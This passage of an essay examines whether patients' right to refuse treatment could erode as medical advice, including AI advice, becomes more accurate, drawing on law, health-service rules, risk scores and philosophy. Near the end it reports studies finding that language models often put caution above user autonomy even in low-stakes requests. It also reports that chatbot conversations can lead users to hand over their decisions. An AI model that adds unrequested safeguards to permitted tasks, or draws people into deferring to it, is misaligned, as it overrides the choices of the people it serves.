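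The family's lawyer said that this "hollows out" the right to choose that Montgomery had won. The judges disagreed because they thought his rule would confuse patients with too much information, leave doctors unsure what the law required, and make them describe treatments they considered inappropriate. These are sensible worries, but the lawyer had a point, because a judgement that a treatment is unreasonable may include a judgement about what matters in life. If a responsible group of surgeons thought it foolish to give up years of life for a voice, one of them might never tell a singer with cancer of the larynx about radiotherapy.

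A near-infallible adviser could shorten or lengthen the list of treatments that patients hear about. Doctors can often defend several treatments because nobody knows which is best. An adviser who did know might persuade the whole profession that all but one were mistakes, and patients would then hear about only that one. A patient could still refuse it, and if doing nothing were a reasonable alternative, her doctor would have to say so. But the same adviser might also show that a neglected treatment worked, and a doctor who left it out would then struggle to find responsible colleagues to defend the omission.

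### Guidelines, drug budgets and doctors' pay

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service in England on treatment. Its clinical guidelines bind neither doctors nor patients, and a doctor may depart from them when a patient's circumstances or wishes call for something else. NICE's appraisals of new drugs have more legal force, because the health service must normally fund a drug that NICE recommends, usually within three months, if a patient's doctor thinks it suitable.

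The bodies that pay for care have to take guidelines seriously. In 2014 the High Court heard the case of Elizabeth Rose, who wanted to freeze her eggs before a treatment for Crohn's disease that could make her infertile. NICE's guideline recommended offering this, but the local health authority, Thanet Clinical Commissioning Group, wouldn't fund it because it disagreed with NICE about the evidence. The judge ruled that the group couldn't reject a guideline just because it disagreed with the science. A guideline can widen a patient's choices by making it harder for a payer to refuse funding.

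Patients can also have to wait for a treatment that has been approved. NICE has approved tirzepatide, a weight-loss drug, but far more people qualify than the health service can treat at once. According to NHS England's *Quality and Outcomes Framework guidance for 2026/27* (2026), patients must have a minimum body mass index, adjusted for ethnicity, and at least four of five conditions, such as high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes. About 220,000 patients should get drug treatment for obesity this way over three years. Someone with three of the conditions may want the drug and be likely to benefit, but she has to wait or pay for it.

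The same document sets out how general practices earn extra money for giving recommended care. Participation is voluntary, but *Quality and Outcomes Framework, 2025-26* (2026) reports that 98.3 per cent of practices took part. Payment usually depends on the share of eligible patients who receive a treatment or reach a target, but a practice can leave out a patient who declines after talking to a health professional. This removes most of what might otherwise be a strong reason for doctors to press patients into accepting.

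Suppose a practice has 100 patients who ought to take a drug, and 80 take it. If one of the others declines and the practice leaves her out of the count, its rate rises from 80 per cent to 80.8 per cent (80 out of 99). Persuading her would raise it to 81 per cent. The practice therefore gains almost as much by recording her refusal as by changing her mind. This could tempt a busy doctor to accept a refusal too quickly, so NHS England forbids blanket exemptions and asks practices to record reasons and, for most kinds of care, to raise the matter again every year.

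In 2025-26, practices made such adjustments for 28.5 per cent of patients covered by the indicators for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, but for only 1.8 per cent of those covered by the smoking indicators. These figures don't show how many people refused, because practices can also leave out patients who are unsuited to the treatment, don't answer invitations or have only just joined.

The rules are different for routine childhood vaccines. A practice may leave a child out of its figures if the child can't safely have the vaccine or registered too late, but not if the parents refuse. For the first set of vaccines, payment rises from nothing at 89 per cent of babies vaccinated to the maximum of 18 points at 96 per cent. In a practice with 50 babies, one refusal within that range costs about five points, or roughly £1,160 at last year's rate before adjustments for the size of the practice.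 The doctor still can't vaccinate the baby without permission, but she has a financial reason to keep trying to persuade the parents.

The scheme is stricter about refusals of childhood vaccines than about refusals of the shingles vaccine for older adults, where a practice can leave out a patient who declines. Shingles vaccination mainly protects the person who has it. Childhood vaccines also protect other people, and a parent who refuses them is deciding for somebody else. Those differences explain the stricter rule better than the accuracy of the advice does.

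### Two scores meant to protect patients

NarxCare, a program made by the American company Bamboo Health, rates the risk that a patient will misuse or overdose on prescription drugs. Many states have built it into the databases that doctors and pharmacists check before supplying opioids. NarxCare uses the patient's recent prescriptions for controlled drugs, including the doses, how far the prescriptions overlap, and how many doctors and pharmacies she has used. It produces scores from 000 to 999 for opioids, sedatives and stimulants, and another for the risk of overdose.

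Doctors may prescribe despite a high score, and the company says they shouldn't rely on the scores alone. But a doctor who ignores a warning may worry about how it will look to a regulator if the patient later dies. In 2021 Wired described a woman with severe pain from endometriosis whose doctors stopped treating her after her score came up. The database had listed her sick dogs' prescriptions under her name.

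The company hasn't published the full method, and in 2022 the legal scholar Jennifer Oliva argued that independent evidence of its accuracy was lacking. She also warned that it could penalise people with complicated illnesses, who may need prescriptions from several specialists. Even a fairly accurate score would raise many false alarms, because overdoses are rare. To take invented numbers, suppose that five in 1,000 patients will overdose, and that a score flags four of them and a tenth of everybody else. About 96 per cent of the patients it flags wouldn't have overdosed. A flag is therefore a better reason to talk to a patient than to cut off their painkillers.

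Another American tool, published in 2007, estimates the percentage chance that a woman who has had a caesarean will succeed if she attempts a vaginal birth next time. The original version used her age, her body mass index, whether she had ever given birth vaginally, whether the reason for the caesarean was likely to recur, and whether she was Black or Hispanic. Two women who differed only in race could therefore get different estimates. After years of criticism, the developers released a version in 2021 that removed race and ethnicity and added high blood pressure that needs treatment.

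Both versions of the calculator are moderately accurate. If one woman succeeds in giving birth vaginally and another doesn't, the calculator will have given the first a higher chance about three times in four. It was meant to help women decide whether to try vaginal birth, since a failed attempt followed by an emergency caesarean is riskier than a planned caesarean. Some hospitals and practices instead used it to turn away women whose chance was below a cut-off such as 60 per cent. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists says that a low score shouldn't bar a woman from trying.

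Limiting a pregnant woman's demand for a vaginal birth can come close to overriding her refusal of surgery. Unlike a patient who goes home without an opioid, she still has to give birth. If every hospital within reach turns her away, she may end up having surgery she didn't want. The American obstetricians say a hospital that doesn't offer vaginal birth after a caesarean still can't force a woman to have another caesarean, or deny her care if she arrives in labour and refuses one. So she can still refuse in principle, but she has to do it during labour, against the advice of the people looking after her.

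### Dividing livers and paying for care

Since 2018 the United Kingdom has used a transplant benefit score to decide who is offered most livers from donors who have died of brain death. It uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor to estimate how long the patient would live over the next five years with the liver and without it. The difference is the patient's score, and the liver is offered first to the patient with the highest score. Patients who will die within days without a transplant have a separate queue. Surgeons can turn down a liver that doesn't suit their patient, but they can't give it to another of their patients who ranks lower.

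The five-year limit matters a great deal because the score ignores everything after the fifth year. Suppose one patient would live for two of the next five years without a transplant and four and a half with it. Another would live for four of those years without it and almost all five with it, and then perhaps thirty more. Under the score, the first patient gains two and a half years and the second less than one. In 2023 the Financial Times reported the case of Sarah Meredith, a woman in her early thirties who had waited a long time, and doctors' fears that the score worked against younger patients. The same year, doctors writing in The Lancet reported implausible results for some patients with liver cancer.

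NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, has reported fewer deaths on the waiting list since it began. That is a real achievement, but it doesn't settle whether to count years beyond the fifth, which is more a question of fairness than of prediction. The score doesn't measure anyone's ability to decide. A hepatologist who needed a liver would wait in the same queue as everyone else, and any patient may turn down the liver she is offered.

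The fourth algorithm, nH Predict, helps an insurer manage what it pays for. It belongs to naviHealth, a company owned by UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer. Staff enter details about a patient leaving hospital, such as her age, diagnosis, living situation and mobility. The tool compares her with millions of earlier patients and estimates how long she will need care in a nursing home or from another service, and when she should be able to go home.

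UnitedHealth says that nH Predict is only a guide and isn't used to decide coverage. In 2023 the news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep nursing-home stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length, which would leave staff very little room to disagree with the prediction. A Senate subcommittee found in 2024 that the insurer had refused 22.7 per cent of requests for care after hospital in 2022, up from 10.9 per cent in 2020. The company was automating more of its reviews at the time, but the figures don't isolate the effect of nH Predict.

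In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota. They claim that the tool is wrong 90 per cent of the time, and base this on patients winning about nine in ten appeals. They also say that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. Out of 10,000 refusals, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 victories. Those victories are good evidence of 18 mistakes, but we can't infer the error rate for the other 9,980 refusals from them, because patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't.

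In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the families' claims because Medicare law displaced them. He let them proceed with claims that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts and its duty of good faith, because the company had stated in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would decide what to cover. The ruling didn't establish that software had made the decisions or that its predictions were bad. Federal rules already require private Medicare insurers to consider each patient's circumstances, so an insurer may not end her cover based on a prediction alone.

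### A vaccine as the price of a transplant

Annette Lewis, who lived in Alberta, needed an organ transplant to survive. In 2021 her transplant programme told her she would have to be vaccinated against Covid-19 first. She had accepted the other vaccines it required but objected to this one as experimental. Her doctors pointed out that transplant patients take drugs that suppress their immune systems, which makes Covid-19 far more dangerous to them. If she died of it, an organ that might have saved somebody else would be lost too.

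Lewis sued, claiming that the requirement violated her rights to life, conscience and equality under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The court dismissed her case in *Lewis v Alberta Health Services* (2022). It held that the Charter doesn't govern doctors' clinical judgments about who is suitable for a transplant, and that the requirement wouldn't have violated her rights even if the Charter applied. Alberta's Court of Appeal agreed later that year, and the Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear the case in June 2023. Lewis died that August without a transplant.

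Nobody vaccinated Lewis against her will, but her refusal wasn't entirely free, because it meant losing her only chance of surviving. Whether the vaccine requirement was fair depends mainly on its connection to the transplant. A surgeon can reasonably refuse to transplant a kidney into someone who won't take the drugs that stop her body rejecting it, and the vaccine requirement had a similar purpose. But a hospital that refused to set a woman's broken leg until she accepted a vaccine for her own good would be using her pain to get around her right to refuse it.

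Better prediction could make conditions like this more common. A near-infallible adviser might discover that a patient's sleep, diet, marriage or willingness to take a daily walk affected how long a new organ lasted. A transplant programme could cite the organ shortage to justify each requirement, and a patient who wanted to live might have to follow its orders in most parts of her life.

### Is deference already eroding?

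| Case | What it limits | Reason offered | Could the patient still refuse treatment? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burke | Treatments a doctor must provide | Professional standards | Yes |
| McCulloch | Treatments a doctor must mention | Professional standards, the patient's good | Yes |
| Tirzepatide rules | Access to a drug on the health service | Scarcity | Yes |
| Payments for childhood vaccines | A practice's income when parents refuse | The child's good, harm to others | Parents could, but the practice might lose money |
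| NarxCare | Access to opioids and similar drugs | The patient's good, harm to others | Yes |
| Calculator for birth after caesarean | Help with a vaginal birth | The good of the patient and her baby | In principle, but she might have to do so during labour |
| Transplant benefit score | Access to a donated liver | Scarcity | Yes |
| nH Predict | Payment for care after hospital | Professional standards on what care is necessary, and cost | Yes |
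| Lewis | Access to a donated organ | Scarcity, the patient's good | Yes, but she lost her chance of a transplant |

Someone who thinks deference is eroding could point out that these limits have much in common, since institutions increasingly use scores to decide what people can have, and patients find scores hard to dispute. Whitman and Rizzo's worry that mild rules lead to more intrusive ones also applies, because a hospital that withholds treatments on a program's advice might later impose treatments for the same reason.

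But the strictest limits don't go with the most accurate tools, as they should if better tools were driving the limits. The birth calculator ranks a pair of women wrongly about a quarter of the time. Nobody has shown that NarxCare or nH Predict is reliable enough to deserve much confidence, yet patients have lost pain relief and nursing care after institutions consulted these tools. Institutions seem to adopt scores because they have to ration something, save money or defend themselves against blame, and a mediocre score can serve all three purposes.

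The law on informing patients has also moved in their favour as medicine has improved. In 1985 the House of Lords largely let the medical profession decide which risks to disclose. Montgomery won her case thirty years later, after treatment had become far more effective. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that rights automatically shrink as expertise grows. But the doctors were human and often disagreed with one another, so this history is weak evidence of how courts would treat an adviser who was almost never wrong.

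The opposite view, that limits on patients' demands are unrelated to the expertise gap, is right about scarcity, because livers would be in short supply even if every patient were a doctor. It is less convincing about opioids, births and the range of treatments a doctor must mention. There, a professional restricts what a patient can get partly because he thinks he knows better than she does what is good for her. This is paternalism about her demands, and better advice could strengthen the case for it.

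Doctors have long practised that kind of paternalism, for instance by refusing to prescribe unnecessary antibiotics. This doesn't mean they are about to start overriding refusals, since withholding a drug, or requiring a prescription for it, doesn't force anything on the patient. The cases in the table can't prove that the patient's veto is secure, because none of them involves force. They wouldn't show, for example, whether hospitals were avoiding the veto by finding more patients incapable of deciding. But they give little support to the claim that limits on what patients can demand have weakened the veto.

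The right to refuse treatment may start to erode through payment rules. An English practice now loses almost no money when an adult declines a statin. If the health service began to count such refusals as failures because the advice had become so reliable, doctors would have a financial reason to wear patients down, even though the legal right to refuse had not changed.

### Can patients refuse AI if nothing else is available?

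A patient may want treatment without AI. Smith and Ives (2025), in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, surveyed 42 people in the United Kingdom, mostly patients and health professionals, about what rules clinicians should follow. Many thought that patients with capacity should be able to reject AI in their care, even if the decision was unwise. But several doubted that patients could use this right in practice. One asked whether a patient who said no would get any treatment at all. Another wondered whether human experts would still be able to read scans after AI had done it for years. A third said that patients can't really use the right without an equally available alternative.

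The survey was a pilot that recruited people through social media and existing networks, so it can't show how common these worries are. Professionals raised similar worries in workshops reported in *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* (Redrup Hill, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023). The 31 participants, who included pathologists, software developers, lawyers and patients' representatives, discussed an AI system that examines cells from the gullet for early signs of disease that can lead to cancer. The patient swallows a small sponge on a string, which collects the cells as a nurse pulls it back up.

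Some participants thought it might be unethical to leave patients who distrust AI with no other way to get their results. Others replied that patients have never chosen how a laboratory handles their samples, and that offering a choice of methods could waste money in a health service that can't meet demand. They also thought that keeping humans involved for its own sake could be dangerous, because delays in an overloaded service harm patients. The pathologists expected that they would oversee the AI and handle the difficult cases, but they worried about how their successors would learn to do that without seeing easy ones.

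English law treats a patient's objection to AI much as the judges treated Burke's claim. Redrup Hill and colleagues think that a patient can refuse treatment because she distrusts the AI that guided it, and they see no reason why she couldn't object to an AI reading her slides. But she has no common-law right to insist that a human read them instead. Data protection law might help her a little. As it stood in 2023, it restricted significant decisions made solely by automated means and gave people a right to human intervention. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened those rules but kept tighter limits for sensitive information such as health data. The rules don't apply when a person is meaningfully involved in the decision, so a hospital could avoid them by having a doctor make the final diagnosis, even if AI did nearly all the work.

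A right to refuse treatment can have value even when there is no good alternative, because the patient can still keep the treatment out of her body. That matters to people who refuse blood or a feeding tube. But patients usually cannot insist on an older method because they trust it more. For example, a hospital does not have to stock ether for a patient who distrusts modern anaesthetics.

The worry is much more serious if the veto is supposed to protect people from domination. If every hospital relied on the same AI and no human could do its work, a patient who refused it would go without a diagnosis. She would still have the legal right to refuse, but if she feared she had cancer, she could hardly use it.

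Here the expertise gap reduces the patient's choices. As the AI improves, hospitals find it harder to justify paying people to do the same job less well, and fewer people learn to do it. The health service could keep some human pathologists in practice for patients who want them. They would probably be slower and miss more cancers than the AI, and other patients would bear part of the cost, so the service would have to decide how much to spend on letting people choose worse care.

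## Would people hand over their decisions without being overruled?

Patients could keep the right to refuse treatment but rarely use it, even if no doctor overruled them, because many may prefer someone else to decide. It would then be like the right of defendants to represent themselves in court, which most have but few want to use.

### How many patients want to decide?

In 2005 the physician Wendy Levinson and colleagues published a survey of about 2,750 American adults. Of these, 96 per cent wanted doctors to offer them choices and ask their opinion, but 52 per cent preferred to leave the final decision to the doctor.

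Other surveys give very different figures. Davies and Parker (2022), in *Doctors as Appointed Fiduciaries*, cite a study of just over 2,000 Americans with chronic illnesses in which 69 per cent said they preferred to leave decisions about their care to their doctor. They also cite a much larger meta-analysis in which only 32 per cent wanted the doctor to decide and a majority wanted to decide together with the doctor. In a 2020 survey of 406 people with chronic diseases in Ethiopia, reported in *Patient engagement in decision making and associated factors among outpatients*, 83.1 per cent thought the care provider should make the important decisions, and 87.2 per cent would go along with advice even if they disagreed with it.

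Some of this variation comes from the questions researchers asked. *Congruence between patients' preferred and perceived participation in medical decision-making*, a review of 44 studies, found that patients more often wanted a passive role when asked about medical decisions in general than when asked about a specific treatment. Most patients wanted to share the decision, though people with cancer were more likely than others to want a passive role. On average, 60 per cent of patients had the role they wanted. The rest generally wanted more say than they felt they had, so it seems unlikely that hospitals are pressing decisions on many reluctant people.

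Patients can also want a doctor to choose without giving up the power to refuse. *Shared decision making in surgery* describes several studies in which patients wanted detailed information but preferred the surgeon to make the decision. In one of them, women with breast cancer wanted guidance because they didn't trust their own ability to decide. They still felt the surgeon's decisions were partly theirs, because they had discussed them and could have refused. Their willingness to let the surgeon choose may have depended on having that veto. A survey question about who should make the final decision can't, alone, distinguish these women from patients who would let a surgeon operate over their objections.

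All of these patients had ordinary doctors in mind. More of them would presumably let an adviser who was almost never wrong decide for them. Respecting patients' choices would then lead to fewer bad decisions, without anyone being overruled.

### When obeying serves a person better

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed the "normal justification thesis". It holds that one person normally has legitimate authority over another if she would better follow the reasons that already apply to her by treating his directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. A woman with diabetes, for example, already has reasons to get her insulin dose right, such as avoiding a coma and keeping her sight. If she would come closer to the right dose by doing what her specialist says than by working it out herself, the thesis supports his authority over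 the dose.

Raz holds that an authority's directive replaces a person's own reasons about what to do, rather than adding one more to weigh. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) sets out the corresponding argument about belief, known as the track-record argument. If an adviser reliably outperforms someone, mixing in her own judgment will tend to make her less accurate than simply adopting the adviser's.

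The patients in the earlier calculation are right 60 per cent of the time. If their adviser is right 90 per cent of the time and his errors are independent of theirs, they make 900 correct decisions per thousand by always following him. If they instead follow their own judgment in a random tenth of their disagreements with him, they make 870. With an adviser who is right 99 per cent of the time, the figures are 990 and 951. Rejecting the adviser's view in a tenth of disagreements therefore leads to 30 fewer correct decisions per thousand in the first case and 39 fewer in the second.

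On Raz's thesis, authority grows with the expertise gap, because a better adviser can improve on the judgment of more people about more subjects. Raz thought that authority varied from person to person, so an expert pharmacologist might not be bound by the government's rulings on drug safety even if most citizens were. A near-infallible adviser would leave few such exceptions, and even the pharmacologist would probably do better by obeying. The adviser could have this authority without anyone having agreed to it.

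In later work Raz stated a second condition, the independence condition, which limits authority to matters on which it is better to act on the right reasons than to decide for oneself. Setting an insulin dose easily meets this condition, since hardly anyone would rather choose her own dose than have the correct one. Choosing a husband probably doesn't meet it. The singer choosing between ten years without her voice and six years with it could reasonably say that her decision is more like choosing a husband than setting an insulin dose.

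The condition gives her only limited protection if it weighs the value of deciding for oneself against the value of deciding correctly, because higher stakes and better advice can then tip the balance. Someone may care more about choosing her own treatment than about gaining an extra month of life, but less than about gaining thirty years. As advice improved, advisers would gain authority over more of the decisions that people now regard as their own. The condition would rule out any adviser's authority only where most of a decision's value lies in making it oneself, as may be true of marriage or religion. Some refusals of treatment are decisions of this kind, though refusing a statin usually isn't.

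Lange rejects the view that an AI's output should simply replace a person's own reasons. He thinks she should normally defer to a system that has proved more reliable than she is, but should hold back in four situations:

- the question is outside the area in which anyone has validated the system;
- there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees with it;
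- she has a reason that it plausibly didn't consider.

These exceptions aren't random, so the figures above don't count against them. A patient who knows that the scan isn't hers will do better by speaking up than by obeying. But as an adviser improves, these rules have fewer mistakes to catch, and the patient has to apply them well or she will lose more than she gains.

The moral philosopher Stephen Darwall objected that Raz's thesis doesn't explain authority. It may show that a person has good reason to treat someone's instructions as if they were orders, but it doesn't follow that the other person has a right to give her orders or to hold her to account for disobeying. Suppose a man would save much more for his retirement if he did whatever his thrifty sister told him. If he ignores her and buys a boat, he has been foolish, but he hasn't wronged her and doesn't owe her an apology. This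 would still be true if she were a better judge of pensions.

A defender of Raz could answer that some authorities do seem to have their authority because of the results they produce. A harbour master is entitled to direct ships because they would collide if every captain followed his own judgment. But ships need someone to coordinate them, while one woman's operation seldom affects anyone else's, so Darwall's objection is strong in her case. The objection also leaves her free to give someone authority by asking them to take it, as the man would if he gave his sister control of his bank account.

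### Running someone's life at their own request

In "Outsourcing Self-Government" (2010), the philosopher Mikhail Valdman asks what a person would lose by asking a wiser agency to make her decisions according to her own values. The agency might choose her job, her flat and her medical treatment, and each choice would suit her better than the one she would have made. She could not complain that anyone had overruled her. Valdman doubts that governing one's own life has value in itself, so he thinks the loss would be much smaller than most people expect.

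In Enoch's terms, such a life would fit her commitments, but she would no longer have the final word on it. She gave that up freely, so nobody can object that it was taken from her. Anyone who thinks she has lost something important has to say what is missing from the life itself.

People need other people's knowledge to act on their own values, so autonomy can't require independence from it. A man who wants children one day and has a vasectomy without realising that it will make him infertile has defeated his own plans. He needed to know about the infertility, but not how the body produces sperm, and it would have made no difference if he had learned this from a doctor. He can treat a doctor's word as evidence, much as he would treat the result of a clinical trial, and decide how far to rely on it. Accepting good advice can therefore make a decision more his own. But if he thinks that a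 fairly good doctor is almost never wrong, he will give the doctor's word too much weight and may end up with a treatment that doesn't fit his values.

This defends a patient who believes her adviser and then makes her own decision. Valdman's agency makes the decision for people, so defending it would also require showing that they can hand over some of the work of applying their values.

Wilkinson and Levy (2024), in *Scaffolding informed consent*, argue that people hand over decisions all the time without being overruled. A Catholic may believe that God is three persons in one and leave it to theologians to say what that means. Someone else may be committed to equality but only vaguely know what it requires. Most people make such commitments more precise by talking to people they trust and watching how those people behave. Wilkinson and Levy call this "scaffolded autonomy". On their account,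 other people are part of the thinking behind a decision as well as sources of information for it. A patient who decides alone may therefore express her own values less well.

Wilkinson and Levy apply this to a recently divorced woman of 43 who has breast cancer. Before discussing which treatment might be best, her doctor asks whom she has talked to about big decisions in the past. The doctor then asks what kind of help she would like. Some patients want only the facts, others want help working out their priorities or a recommendation, and some want the doctor to decide. The woman may choose any of these. Wilkinson and Levy compare the doctor to a walking guide, who may carry most of the load for one walker and only point out a route to another.

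Scaffolded autonomy therefore allows much deference, including some of what Valdman describes. But Wilkinson and Levy add that "outsourcing does not go all the way down". A person knows without help that she values fairness, even if she needs help to apply it. If everyone waited for someone else to say what fairness requires, nobody would work it out.

An agency with millions of clients could bring that situation closer. It could apply the values its clients had when they signed up, but people's values develop as they meet new situations and argue about them. If the clients stopped doing this, the agency would have to keep applying their old values or develop new ones for them. This is a better objection to Valdman than an appeal to independence, but it applies mainly to people who hand over most of their decisions, and hardly at all to a woman who lets the agency choose her antibiotics.

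AI could also help people decide without deciding for them. In *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025) propose that a patient first discuss her aims with a doctor, then go home and question a clinically validated language model for as long as she likes. The model would help her apply her values to the options. It would then write a report on her concerns and anything she still seemed to misunderstand. The doctor would read the report, talk through the gaps with her and confirm her consent. If the reports hardly ever revealed a problem, busy doctors would be tempted to drop this last conversation, which keeps a human check on the process.

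It may also be hard to tell help from pressure. Wilkinson and Levy point out that one patient may work out what she thinks by talking to her parents, while another may be pushed into a decision that isn't hers. They don't think it is enough to ask whether a patient would have decided differently without the influence, because good advice changes decisions too. The same difficulty would arise with a persuasive AI, and a doctor who saw only the AI's report might not notice the pressure.

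### Can a patient sign away her veto?

Patients already tell doctors, "You choose." Davies and Parker worry that this is ambiguous, because the patient may be either accepting the option the doctor has just recommended or asking the doctor to take over. In its guidance, the General Medical Council discusses patients who ask a doctor to decide for them, but also says that nobody else can make a decision on behalf of an adult with capacity. Davies and Parker would let a patient formally appoint her doctor to make a particular decision in her interests. The doctor would have to learn what she cared about, and she would keep control of all her other decisions.

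A patient could make several kinds of concession in such an arrangement, and some are easier to defend than others. She could decline to hear the details of her treatment, as people who hate medical talk already do. She could let the doctor choose among the reasonable options. Or she could agree in advance that the doctor may treat her even if she later objects, which, unlike the first two, would give up her right to refuse treatment.

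Davies and Parker don't propose the third. Their patient could take the decision back at any stage, an arrangement they describe as "conditional" control. One objection is that she would still carry the burden she wanted to escape, because she could have stopped anything the doctor did. That may trouble some patients, but others would find the arrangement a relief, just as a taxi passenger can fall asleep in the back even though she could tell the driver to stop at any time.

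One argument for waivers that can't be revoked draws on Homer's *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore his pleas, so that he can hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them. A patient who expects to panic before an operation might similarly want her surgeon to go ahead whatever she says. If the panic takes away her capacity, as it did in *Re MB*, doctors may already be able to treat her in line with her earlier wishes. An irrevocable waiver would make a difference only if she still had capacity and had changed her mind. The surgeon would then be operating on a competent woman who was telling him to stop, and her present refusal would be what Groll calls structurally decisive.

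She might reply that she also had capacity when she signed. Davies and Parker describe two ways of thinking about this. If respecting autonomy means honouring the choices people make at the time, she should be free to give up later choices. If it means protecting their ability to choose over a whole life, some choices shouldn't bind them, such as agreeing to become an indentured servant. A waiver for one operation takes away far less choice than servitude. But a standing waiver given to an adviser for every future illness would be much closer to it, because at 30 she would be deciding for herself at 70, when she couldn't know what she would value by then.

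A revocable waiver can also be hard to revoke in practice. A patient who has asked to hear nothing won't know when to object, so she probably needs at least a little information to use her right to take back the decision. Davies and Parker raise this point but leave it open. The patient also needs an alternative to the adviser she is dismissing, which she may not have if hospitals have stopped employing people who can do its work.

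The way a hospital offers the waiver matters too. Davies and Parker want patients to remain in charge unless they choose otherwise. Suppose a hospital instead printed on its admission form that an AI would choose the treatment unless the patient ticked a box. Many people would leave the default alone, as they do with pension enrolment, especially if they were ill and frightened. Most patients might then give up their decisions without choosing to.

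In *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism*, Hofmann (2026) warns that relying on algorithmic recommendations may mean ceding control to a machine with "all the hallmarks of traditional paternalism". This warning seems too strong for a patient who understands what she is giving up and can take it back. It fits the patient who failed to tick the box much better. It also fits one of Hofmann's own examples, in which people must accept the conditions set by a municipality's scheduling software to get public benefits.

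### What people already hand over to AI

Many people ask chatbots to decide things for them without signing any waiver. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. With an automated tool designed to protect users' privacy, they looked for conversations that could lead a person to hold false beliefs, adopt value judgments that weren't really hers, or act against her own values. They called this "disempowerment potential".

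Even the most common kind of severe case, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The risks were more common when people discussed relationships, lifestyle or health than when they discussed technical subjects. In one group of conversations, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and received complete messages, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. They seemed to use the messages with little or no change and came back for more. Other users called the chatbot "Master", asked its permission for everyday decisions and told it, "you know better than me".

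Some people who sent messages that Claude had drafted later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Yet in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got more approval than average. If people tend to like exchanges in which they give up too much, an adviser trained to please them may learn to take over more of their decisions. Sharma and colleagues also allow that the ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer, in which case some users were getting what they wanted.

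Moderate and severe cases also appeared to increase among the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why, since different people may have started leaving ratings. The study covers only one company's chatbot, and two of its four authors work for that company. The researchers could see only single conversations, so they mostly measured the risk of harm and seldom knew what anyone did afterwards. They also point out that deference isn't harmful in itself. Someone who asks a chatbot to choose their dinner every night may be happy doing so.

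An adviser's own habits also affect how much people hand over. In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) gave the same ten scenarios to 1,649 American adults and 27 language models. Each scenario described a request to an AI and offered two responses that put different values first, such as safety, honesty or the user's autonomy. Four scenarios set autonomy against another value, two with high stakes and two with low. The researchers showed each pair of responses in both orders and counted only choices that stayed the same. The table shows how often people, and the newest model tested from each family, chose autonomy.

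| Who chose | High stakes | Low stakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 46% | 54% |
| Grok | 41% | 33% |
| Claude | 14% | 28% |
| DeepSeek | 5% | 3% |
| GPT | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini | 0% | 0% |
| Llama | 0% | 0% |

Safety training, which teaches models to be cautious about dangerous requests, may explain the low figures. Mitic and colleagues accept that it could account for the high-stakes results but reject it for the low-stakes ones, where the share of autonomous choices fell by an average of 22 percentage points between the oldest and newest models in each family. They can't identify the cause, but suggest that companies may be responding to the same benchmarks, regulators and threats to their reputation.

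These choices may have little to do with overruling anyone, as one of the low-stakes scenarios shows. A user with limited savings and no new job has had a bad day at work and asks for help writing a letter of immediate resignation. In the autonomy response, the AI writes the letter. In the other, it first goes through the user's savings, health insurance and job prospects, then writes whatever the user decides on. A model that prefers the second response is acting like a doctor who makes sure a patient understands her refusal before accepting it. Many people would want that from a friend, though some would find it patronising.

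People's preferences may have differed widely between the two low-stakes scenarios. In the one about satire, 74 per cent chose autonomy. If both scenarios count equally towards the 54 per cent average, only about a third chose it for the resignation letter. Two scenarios at each level of stakes are too few to show how people feel about autonomy in general, and the participants were all Americans recruited online. The study also tested the models' default behaviour, which users can often change by asking. It gives some reason to expect AI advisers to slow people down more than many would like, but it doesn't show that advisers would refuse to accept a final decision.

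### Losing the skill of deciding

People who hand over a kind of decision may get worse at making it, which would widen the expertise gap that made handing it over seem sensible. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) describes a field experiment in which students did better while they could use GPT-4 but later did worse without it than students who had never had it. A version that worked more like a tutor, with guidance from teachers, largely prevented the loss. Hofmann cites a study in which doctors who examine the bowel for cancer lost some of their skill after working with AI.

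Heydari gives an example of how the gap between people's scores with and without AI can mislead. If their score with AI falls from 90 to 85 while their score without it falls from 80 to 70, the AI's apparent benefit rises from 10 points to 15, even though people are doing worse either way. Similarly, if an adviser stays right 90 per cent of the time while his patients' own accuracy falls from 60 to 50 per cent, the gap between them widens by ten points, although the adviser has not improved.

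On Raz's thesis, an adviser could gain authority over people by making them dependent on him and so weakening their judgment. This is a problem for anyone who thinks authority should grow with the expertise gap. A defender of Raz could reply that people also have reason to maintain their judgment, so an adviser who damages it serves them badly. That reply is sensible, but it requires considering how years of obedience affect a person, as well as whether each decision was right.

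A revocable waiver protects a patient less than it seems to. She can take back a decision in a moment, but as Heydari points out about work in general, giving a task back to someone doesn't immediately restore the skill to do it. A test of her present ability can't show how much skill she has lost, because nobody knows how well she would have judged after years of deciding for herself.

Some losses of skill hardly matter. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. Patients have never been much good at reading scans, and most people face a decision about cancer too rarely to get any practice at it. The most important skills for them to keep are more general, such as noticing when an explanation doesn't fit their own experience, knowing what they care about, and telling a confident expert that they disagree. People practise these on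 small matters, like whether a drug's side effects are worth putting up with. Someone who has let an adviser settle every such question for twenty years would still have the legal right to refuse an operation, but might find it very hard to tell whether she wanted to.
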